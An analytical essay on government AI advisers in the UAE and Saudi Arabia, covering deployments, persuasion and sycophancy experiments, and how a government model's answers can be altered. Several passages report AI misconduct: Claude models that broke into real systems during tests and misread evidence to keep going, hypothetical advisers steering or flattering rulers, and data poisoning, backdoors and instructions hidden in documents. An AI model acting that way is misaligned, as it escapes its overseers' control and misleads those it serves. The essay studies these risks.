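In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), members of a government program for Emirati experts also said that the adviser would support ministers without replacing people in decision-making. One of them, Sultan al-Raisi, called for clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. Another, Mohammed al-Ketbi, expected government AI to help leaders make decisions and also help carry them out. These are sensible descriptions of how the adviser should work, but ministers don't have to follow what the experts said in an interview.

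### From testing to daily use

A week after the Cabinet approved the adviser, Mansour's council reviewed the wider agentic AI project. The project's first phase had focused on training staff, listing and assessing services, and setting priorities, according to Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The council also reviewed the services that ministries planned to launch with agentic AI in the next phase. More than four months into the two-year project, the government was still largely preparing, understandably, since it needed to list its services before converting them.

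Government bodies were due to report on their use of AI at annual meetings from November 8 to 10 (tbreak, 2026). Later that month the UAE Cabinet unveiled FedAI, a shared platform for federal AI systems. The prime minister presented it on November 25 as part of his plan to use AI across government services (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

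FedAI gives federal bodies a common place to build and run AI systems inside government infrastructure, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). A ministry that wanted an agent to process business licenses could browse a list of approved suppliers and check what each product needed to work with existing systems. It could also run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on servers under Emirati control. In principle, the next ministry with a similar problem could reuse the result.

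The first 17 partners include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian AI developer Cohere. Four of the 17 are G42 and its companies Inception42, Presight and Core42. Tahnoon therefore controls the group with the most places on the list of companies that can supply AI to the federal government.

Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and a deputy prime minister, attended the announcement of the partners. He wrote that the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work (Al Bayan, *حمدان بن محمد*, 2026). His statement is better evidence than most of the slogans because it implies that much federal AI was still being tested in late November.

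### OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

The emirate of Abu Dhabi has its own AI program alongside the federal one, and its decisions involve far more money. In February 2026 its Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would work with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into procurement and personnel management. The department wanted Abu Dhabi to have the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027.

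On November 2, Khaled bin Mohamed, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, met Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Khaled then watched the signing of four agreements, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes in the state news agency's words.

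| Partners of OpenAI | Purpose | Evidence of use at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | Check applications for permits and certificates against the rules | A pilot on food imports was already running |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | Find and analyze investments and assess their risks | None announced |
| The oil company Adnoc and G42 | Plan oil and gas fields, then support decisions across the business | None announced |
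| Inception42 | Bring OpenAI's models to government, companies and schools for five years | None announced |

To build the permit system, the emirate translates a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can read. An AI system then compares each application with the rules and gives the official an assessment traceable to a particular rule. Officials remain responsible for the final decision, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The pilot runs at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority and uses chips inside the UAE.

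An official who doubts an assessment can therefore look up the rule. If the AI wrongly rejects a shipment of cheese, the importer will complain and someone can find the error within days. A Cabinet recommendation is much harder to check, because a minister can't look up whether a new policy will raise growth, and the result may take years to appear. Success with food imports is good evidence that AI can help apply rules, but not that the Cabinet AI Adviser gives good advice on which rules to make.

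The Mubadala agreement could be more important than either system. Advice that moved even 1 percent of Mubadala's portfolio would move more than $3 billion. The fund's supplier, Inception42, belongs to G42, in which Mubadala owns shares. MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded, has invested in OpenAI. If Mubadala asked the system whether to put more money into G42 or OpenAI, it would be relying on software from companies that would benefit if the answer were yes.

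The software would not necessarily favor them. Investment bankers advise on deals that earn them fees, and their clients learn to discount the advice. Mubadala's analysts can do the same if they write their own assessments instead of just editing the machine's. The announcement promised "more informed investment decisions" but did not specify how much weight the AI's analysis would carry.

Adnoc will first use AI to plan the development of oil and gas fields. The company says that AI could produce a complete plan in hours instead of months, according to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later, AI agents are to analyze supply, demand, prices and profit margins before the company pumps the oil. Human experts will oversee major decisions. The companies have not disclosed the contract's value or a starting date.

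Khaled, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, attended the signing. He chairs the executive committee of Adnoc's board, so he will presumably see plans that AI has helped to write, whether or not he uses ChatGPT himself.

The five-year agreement has the vaguest purpose and perhaps the widest reach. Under it, OpenAI and Inception42 will sell products to large Emirati organizations and help install them. An office that wants AI advice could then buy it mostly ready-made, without a Cabinet announcement.

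### Saudi uses

Saudi Arabia's closest known equivalent to the Emirati systems is Estishraf, a platform SDAIA uses to combine data from across government and produce analyses and forecasts for senior officials. Estishraf is several years older than the Cabinet AI Adviser. In 2020 SDAIA announced that its work with data and AI had identified more than 40 billion riyals (over $10 billion) in possible savings and extra revenue. That figure doesn't measure how much the government actually saved or collected.

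The kingdom's more visible systems help people manage crowds and oil operations. During the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, SDAIA's Baseer platform analyzes camera images to count people and warn of dangerous crowding. In 2024 Aramco presented Metabrain, a language model with 250 billion parameters that the company had trained partly on its own records. Metabrain was meant to recommend options for new wells and forecast prices, much as Adnoc now hopes to do with OpenAI.

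Evidence about capture would have to come from the Royal Court and the Public Investment Fund. Both can afford the best models, and neither has to disclose what software its analysts use. It is not publicly known whether AI regularly plays a part in the crown prince's decisions. He chairs SDAIA's board, so its analyses can easily reach him, but that does not prove he reads them.

The contrast with the UAE may reflect differences in publicity as much as differences in practice. Emirati leaders like to announce that they are the first in the world to do something with AI. An absolute ruler who trusted an AI adviser might prefer not to mention it. So the announcements alone don't show that the Saudi crown prince depends less on AI than Emirati ministers do.

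### What the governments have not disclosed

It is unclear which model the Cabinet AI Adviser runs on. In February 2026, OpenAI officials said they were designing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government with G42, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). That version and the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's state laboratory would be obvious candidates, but no public evidence connects either of them to the Cabinet.

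The government has not published the adviser's error rate. It could test the system on proposals from ten years ago, without showing it the results, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The test would be imperfect because the model may have read about the results during training. But without such a figure, nobody outside the government can tell whether the adviser is better than a competent team of economists.

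The government also has not said whether it keeps a full log of the adviser's recommendations, who can read it, or whether an outside auditor will. A log would show how often ministers follow the advice. If they followed it 98 times in 100, the advice might be excellent, or the ministers might have stopped reading the proposals. To tell which, an auditor would need to see the cases where ministers disagreed with the system and what happened next.

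Informal use is even harder to trace. The government presents FedAI partly as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools, which suggests that some officials already use public chatbots for work. This is likely, since Gulf News reports that 70.1 percent of the UAE's working-age population uses AI. An aide who asks a chatbot to shorten a report for a minister brings AI into the decision, possibly without the minister ever knowing.

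The same could happen in a ruler's private office, and the ruler could also consult a chatbot himself. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion, and Swedish newspapers criticized him for it. That year the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked which podcasts to appear on. A newspaper in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would be very unlikely to get such records from a royal court.

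## Could an AI adviser steer a ruler's decisions?

An AI adviser could probably steer some of a ruler's decisions, more by choosing what he reads than by winning arguments with him. In experiments, AI systems have moved ordinary people's political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and changed how people divided a budget. But most of the effect on opinions fades within months, and nobody is known to have run such an experiment on a head of government.

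A hypothetical example is set in a cabinet like the UAE's, where an official AI adviser assesses each policy, recommends action and tracks what ministries do afterward. The energy ministry proposes that the federal government pay part of the electricity bills of new data centers for ten years. The subsidy would cost 800 million dirhams (about $220 million) and create 400 permanent jobs. An AI system with a goal of gaining more computing power would have a reason to favor the subsidy, but a harmless system might also favor it if its training data included too many press releases about data centers.

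### Evidence and options

The adviser starts by compiling a file of evidence from abroad. It reports that data centers pay a large share of the local taxes in Loudoun County, Virginia. It omits Ireland, where data centers came to use about a fifth of the country's electricity and the grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Every statement in the file is true, so a minister could check them all and still miss the problem. An engineer with power grid experience would probably ask about Ireland, but she would have to be shown the file first.

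Perhaps nobody yet knows how much spare electricity the country will have in eight years. Ministers who admitted this could pay for a study and wait. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. A cabinet that receives a confident AI assessment may therefore never order the study.

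Next, the adviser drafts the options. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger joked that officials who wanted to keep the present policy would offer a president only two alternatives, nuclear war and surrender. The adviser could similarly present the energy ministry's plan between two extremes, a permanent subsidy for every data center and no subsidy at all. It might leave out a subsidy limited to data centers that build their own solar plants. The finance ministry is best placed to notice the omission, because it would have to pay and has its own economists. It is less likely to notice if those economists use the same AI system to write their comments.

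An AI system can narrow the options even if it has no aim. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study of managers who used ChatGPT for a problem involving employees' behavior and working conditions. They were more likely to propose tighter control of the staff than solutions centered on employees. The study used a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may have different tendencies, but a manager who sees only the finished list of ideas cannot easily find out what those tendencies are.

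### The recommendation

The adviser then has to word its recommendation. It can describe the subsidy as 400 skilled jobs or as a cost of 2 million dirhams per job. Both descriptions are correct, and a minister with ten other files to read may remember only one.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to this situation. The researchers asked 299 Americans to play a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant sent a first plan to a chatbot, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final plan. The researchers had secretly given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative bias. Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to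 a liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.

Recognizing the bias did not reduce its effect, though people who reported knowing more about AI were swayed slightly less. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than any a government would buy now. But the participants had no budget office to consult, no voters to face, and no consequences for changing their minds.

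The bias in that experiment was deliberate, but models also differ by accident. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave eight models a series of foreign policy decisions. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, some widely used models leaned toward escalation where others recommended de-escalation. All eight recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues list the models, which date from 2024, in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*. A foreign ministry that changed AI suppliers could become more or less aggressive without anyone intending it.

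Some evidence suggests that accidental bias matters less than deliberate bias, at least in conversation. Researchers at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that voters moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's political position when the researchers steered the conversation. The researchers detected no effect when the same models talked naturally. A cabinet adviser also chooses which evidence and options to present, and the experiment did not test the effect of those choices.

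### The argument with the minister

Suppose the finance minister reads the recommendation and dislikes it. She can question the adviser at any hour, and it can argue back.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest experiments on such conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models shifted ratings by about 10 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

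The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies and found that giving people new information worked best. Telling the model about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. This counts somewhat against Harari's idea that an AI would control a ruler by learning his private fears. But the models had only a few facts about each person and nine minutes, whereas Harari has in mind a companion that drops hints for months, which nobody has tested on this scale.

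Training made a larger difference. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and then sent that reply. Training methods of this kind raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and the models also became less accurate. A government's AI supplier could get the same result without meaning to if it trained an adviser on how often ministers accepted the adviser's recommendations, because that would reward persuasion.

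A ruler already has skilled human persuaders around him, so it also matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

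The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was getting its facts wrong. The finance minister has staff who can check claims, but the AI made an average of 37 per conversation, and checking that many would take the staff some time.

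These effects shrink with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation may therefore have little effect on a cabinet vote about the subsidy a year later, but this decay offers no protection if the minister talks to the adviser on the morning of the vote. It is also unknown whether the effects of daily conversations add up or people get used to them.

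People's opinions are probably harder to change on subjects they already care about. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after talking to them for about six minutes. A ruler's opinion of a favorite project may be more like a voter's opinion of a presidential candidate than like an opinion about electricity pricing.

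AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. In its comparison of AI with canvassers, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. Participants were giving away real money, but the sums were too small for us to infer much about a decision worth 800 million dirhams.

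Knowing that an adviser is a machine may not protect ministers from being persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that a text about US policy came from an expert AI model and others that it came from a human policy expert. The AI label did not make the text less persuasive. It identified the source but did not help readers judge whether the text was right.

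### When the subsidy is the ruler's own idea

The adviser might also go wrong by telling the prime minister what he wants to hear, a tendency in AI models called *sycophancy*. If he had suggested the subsidy himself, a sycophantic adviser would find reasons to support it, and he would feel that an impartial expert had confirmed his judgment.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted sycophantic models more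 and were more inclined to use them again. So a system trained on its user's approval could plausibly become more flattering and more influential.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that even a sycophantic model could make decisions less one-sided. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included dividing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The AI flattered them and gave about eight arguments for their side for every five against it. Yet among participants who talked to the AI, those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without it. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected AI to push people apart.

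When the researchers instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, its moderating effect largely disappeared, but people who used it still did not become more extreme than those without AI. This seems to be because a flattering adviser can still mention something the user hadn't thought of. Participants also found the extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable.

The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with none. A ruler's situation differs from both, because he already has advisers and they have strong reasons to flatter him. In Saudi Arabia, where an economist has gone to prison after criticizing a share sale, the crown prince may hear no objections from his staff, so even a mildly sycophantic AI that raised five could improve some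 of his decisions. It would still be dangerous if he stopped listening to the few people who do object, or if a supplier noticed that he renewed the contract after pleasant conversations and so had a reason to make the AI more flattering.

### Two years later

Suppose the cabinet approves the subsidy and the adviser tracks the results. After two years it correctly reports that a dozen data centers have opened, but leaves out that electricity has become more expensive for factories and that six of the data centers would have opened anyway. The ministers conclude that the adviser was right and trust it more with the next proposal.

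*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this step may be the most important. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the one that was always right. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better.

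People relied heavily on the assistants from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In one experiment, participants who had received good advice four times still tended to follow the assistant when it argued for a wrong answer, although this test included only 24 people. An AI adviser could similarly give a ruler good advice on subjects such as ecotourism and plastic bottles for years, then give bad advice on an expensive decision.

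Participants in the experiment could learn the answer to a physics question within minutes, whereas a subsidy may take years to succeed or fail. If the adviser also collects the evidence on its own recommendations, the ministers have less chance of learning whether its advice was right than the participants who got no answers, because the adviser could report false results. Factory owners would see their electricity bills, and the grid company would know how much power it had left, but the ministers might not hear about either unless the information reached them by some route other than the adviser.

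People who consult an AI may not feel the need to look for another source. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny. Wrong advice made people less accurate than they would have been without AI. Yet consulting the AI made them more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer.

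### Is a ruler like the people in these experiments?

The experiments may not show how a ruler would behave. Most of the participants were students or paid volunteers recruited online. A ruler has far more experience of people who want something from him, his decisions have real consequences, and he can order an aide to check a claim.

There is some reason to think so, because elites usually respond much as the public does. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons, cites a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 effects that researchers had measured in both groups. The study reports that more than 98 percent of the effects went in the same direction in both groups, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. But other researchers had found larger gaps on nuclear questions, so the study also ran its experiment on 117 British members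 of parliament. Governments can't assume that this similarity holds for the gravest decisions, which a ruler is most likely to make himself.

The best evidence about people with authority comes from business. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip company. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers before revising their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Because the experiment used one share at one moment, it is weak evidence about AI's skill at forecasting, but it is better evidence that executives can rely on AI too much.

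A sole ruler has no peers, so he can't benefit from talking to them as the executives did. The Saudi crown prince can talk to ministers and consultants, but he can dismiss all of them. The UAE's president has brothers with their own staffs, and talking to them is a little closer to what the executives did.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion only moderately. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. A crown prince who has spent ten years on oil policy might resist bad advice about oil but accept it about AI chips.

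It is reasonable to expect AI to push a ruler in the same direction as it pushed ordinary participants, but the size of the effect is unknown. He may be too suspicious or stubborn to be persuaded. But he may also use the same adviser for decades, while the longest of these experiments gave each person a few short conversations.

### One ruler or five ministers

To see whether it would help to have several people make the decision, suppose an adviser has a 10 percent chance of winning over any one decision-maker. This figure is only illustrative, and no experiment supports it. The adviser would have a 10 percent chance of capturing a sole ruler.

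If five ministers vote, the adviser needs to win three of them. There are ten ways to choose three ministers from five, so the chance of winning exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Adding the chances of winning four or five brings the total to about 0.9 percent, less than a tenth of the adviser's chance of capturing the ruler.

This calculation assumes that each minister has one vote and the same 10 percent chance of giving in, that nobody influences anybody else, and that the ruler accepts the result. The assumption about influence is the weakest. If all five rely on one AI system and always give in together, the chance goes back to 10 percent. If they give in together in half of cases and independently in the rest, the chance is the average of 10 and 0.9, or about 5.4 percent.

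| Who decides | If the adviser wins over each person 10% of the time | If it wins over each person 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | 10% | 60% |
| Majority of five independent ministers | 0.9% | 68% |
| Majority of five who fail together in half of cases | 5.4% | 64% |
| Majority of five who always fail together | 10% | 60% |

The last column shows that a committee protects only against an adviser that usually fails to persuade. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are more often right than wrong, a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter. By the same mathematics, if AI systems become able to persuade most people, adding ministers will make an AI adviser slightly more likely to get its way.

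An adviser could also try more than once. If it made 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of persuading any one person, it would have an 88 percent chance of winning over the sole ruler at least once, but only a 16 percent chance of winning over a majority of the five independent ministers at least once. One success would not amount to capture, and real attempts would not be independent, because a ruler who had caught the adviser once would be more careful.

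Real ministers can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to AI. They know what the prime minister wants, and they hold their posts because he appointed them. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) lists groupthink among the things that AI could affect at the top of the American government, where officials have more freedom to disagree than in either Gulf monarchy. The five independent ministers in the table are therefore an ideal case. To come closer to it, a real finance minister would need her own sources, preferably a different AI system, and some confidence that she would keep her post after voting no.

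### Would current models try?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue. The results therefore measure how well AI can persuade people, not whether an AI system would try to steer a government on its own.

There is evidence that current models sometimes act in ways their users did not want. In summer 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, each reported unauthorized actions by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic described four incidents in which the models broke into real outside systems, and attributed them to recklessness and biased reading of evidence. In the institute's case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions, a Claude model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live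 internet.

None of this shows a model trying to win over a ruler. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight in its own four cases. The tests ran without the usual safeguards, and the exercises called for hacking. Doing too much to finish a hacking exercise is very different from planning for years to influence a crown prince.

The biased reasoning is more relevant to a cabinet than the hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents, repeatedly interpreted signs that it was on the real internet as part of a simulation, which allowed it to continue its task. A government adviser whose task was to speed up lawmaking might similarly interpret doubtful evidence as support for passing laws. Anthropic later tested its monitoring systems on the record of that incident. One of them, which reviews a model's written reasoning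 after the fact, concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped the model. A second AI can therefore be a useful check on the first, but it is less useful if it relies on the first one's account of its actions.

Anthropic has also looked for behavior closer to political influence. Its case studies from summer 2026 give steering a human coworker as an example of what a model might do when it pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. An April risk report from Anthropic considers whether a model with wide access to an organization would manipulate that organization's decisions. Anthropic takes the threat seriously enough to analyze it, but that doesn't mean it has seen this happen in a government.

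An AI adviser could make mistakes or flatter the ruler without any motive to steer him, and there is much more evidence for both than for deliberate steering. Mistakes would probably be scattered, with the adviser recommending some bad subsidies and rejecting some good ones. A flattering adviser would probably agree with the ruler. An auditor could test for flattery by submitting the electricity subsidy twice, once with a note that the prime minister likes it and once with a note that he doesn't. An adviser deliberately steering toward more computing power would probably favor data centers whichever note it received.

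An accidental bias toward data centers would produce the same pattern, so this test could show that the advice was slanted but not why. Finding out why would require access to the model and its training, which a cabinet that buys its AI adviser from a supplier may not have.

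## Who can change what a government's AI system says?

The company that trains an AI model has the most influence over its answers, but a ruler's staff can change them without altering the model, by rewriting its instructions or choosing the information it receives. A government that runs its own model is safer from interference by a foreign developer but depends more on the few people who run the model for it. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has an independent regulator that would look for such changes.

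### Five ways to change an answer

If a Saudi minister asks an AI adviser whether The Line, the mirrored city at Neom, will meet its next deadline, the answer depends first on the text the model learned from in training. The developer chooses that text, but governments write some of it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, but when the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answers were more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

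A Gulf ruler's staff could therefore influence AI training slowly, through the newspapers they control. They would have less success than some governments, because Arabic is the language of about twenty countries that often disagree. Arabic models are also trained on text from Qatar's Al Jazeera, whose closure Saudi Arabia and the UAE demanded in 2017. By contrast, state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur, which has little other material online, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

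A foreign intruder could plant documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Making a model give subtly optimistic answers about The Line would probably be much harder.

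After training a model, developers fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with a smaller set of examples. Human or automated reviewers often compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If reviewers preferred cheerful answers about national projects, a minister who asked about one would get a cheerful answer.

*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) shows how much an answer's score can depend on the reviewer's point of view. For accusations of political repression, the scoring questions written from a government's viewpoint ask whether the answer refutes the accusation and confirms the official account, while those written from the opposition's viewpoint ask whether it does the opposite. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model using only the questions written from the government's viewpoint could end up with a model that denied repression.

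Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, to answer questions on about 300 topics that Chinese censors restrict. A Gulf ministry could use the same method to add restrictions. Without the weights, the ministry or its local partner would need the developer's help, and an intruder would have to break into the developer's systems.

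Standing instructions are easier to change. These are text the model receives before every question, such as "describe national projects respectfully". The developer, the local partner and the minister's office may each add some, as may an intruder who steals a password. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. Users noticed within hours because the answers were bizarre, but few people would notice an instruction to describe The Line's prospects slightly more optimistically.

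The ruler's staff have the most power over which documents a model can use. If they give it only Neom's own progress reports, the minister may get the impression that the project is going well, even from an honest model. An intruder could also alter one of the reports or hide instructions for the model in it.

Open web searches are also biased. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when AI systems cited a country's news outlets, state-controlled media received 16.7 percent of the citations for questions in the country's own language and 6 percent for questions in English. The minister might therefore get a less official account of Neom by asking in English.

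Finally, whoever runs the servers, usually the developer or a cloud company, can replace the model with an altered one, change its instructions or block certain answers. A local partner or an intruder with administrator access to the servers could do the same.

### Three ways to run a model

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can retrain the model | Who could detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
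| US model through the developer's service | The developer | The developer | The developer; customers only by comparing answers |
| US model in local data centers | The developer, on chips in the country | The developer, perhaps with a local partner | The developer; customers only by comparing answers |
| Domestic or open model | The institution that built it, and anyone who has downloaded it | Anyone with the weights | Whoever runs the copy; outsiders only if they can examine it |

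The company that runs a US AI service can change its answers for all customers at once. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that users mocked it, and the company withdrew the update within days. Such a change could already affect Abu Dhabi, since The National (2025) named G42 and Mubadala among the Emirati organizations using OpenAI's technology. A government customer can look for changes by asking the same few hundred questions every week and comparing the answers. This would catch a sudden change in the answers about The Line if the questions covered it.

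Running the same model on local chips gives a government only limited extra control over it. OpenAI began offering this to organizations in the UAE in August 2026, having previously only stored their data there, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The Abu Dhabi government's pilot on food imports uses OpenAI's local service.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists two supported models for the UAE service, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The chips that generate the answers are in the country, but other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may happen abroad, so a confidential cabinet paper could still leave the UAE. Local chips make it harder for foreigners to read the government's questions, but OpenAI still supplies the model and decides how to train it. OpenAI does not list Saudi Arabia as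 a region for either storage or processing.

Domestic models give a government much more control. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic models built by the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, the G42 company Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. The team trained the models from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other material. It released the weights of both versions, so a ministry could run and retrain Jais 2 on its own servers without telling anyone.

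Falcon, from the state laboratory TII, is also open. *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2025) describes how TII improved an existing Falcon model's Arabic by training it further on text originally written in Arabic. The paper presents this as a practical option for groups with small budgets, so a Gulf ministry could afford it.

A domestic model may still be built on a foreign one. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. They built it on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Alibaba had chosen most of what K2 Think was trained on. In 2026, MBZUAI and G42 switched to a base model that MBZUAI had trained itself.

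Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is less open than the Emirati models. Outsiders can download a small 7-billion-parameter version, but Humain offers the 34-billion-parameter version as a closed chat service, according to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. Humain, whose chairman is the crown prince, can inspect the larger version's weights, while independent researchers can only ask it questions.

A government that holds a model's weights can easily detect whether anyone has altered them. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the file when it installs the model, and a later fingerprint will differ if the weights have changed. The fingerprint won't reveal new instructions, missing documents or faults the model already had when it arrived.

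In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A ministry could own all of such a model's weights and still not know that it had been trained to behave this way.

### The case for sovereign AI

Both governments want *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a state can run and adapt without depending on a foreign company. Part of their case is about language. TII's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* describes Arabic AI as essential for schools, governments and customer service, and as mostly overlooked by Western developers. TII also offers Falcon-Emirati, built for the way people in the UAE speak.

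The security argument is at least as good. Few governments would want their cabinet papers on servers that another country's courts or spies could reach. A supplier could also withdraw or change a model at a bad moment. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called the most capable open models "essential" when his company joined an alliance to support them (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

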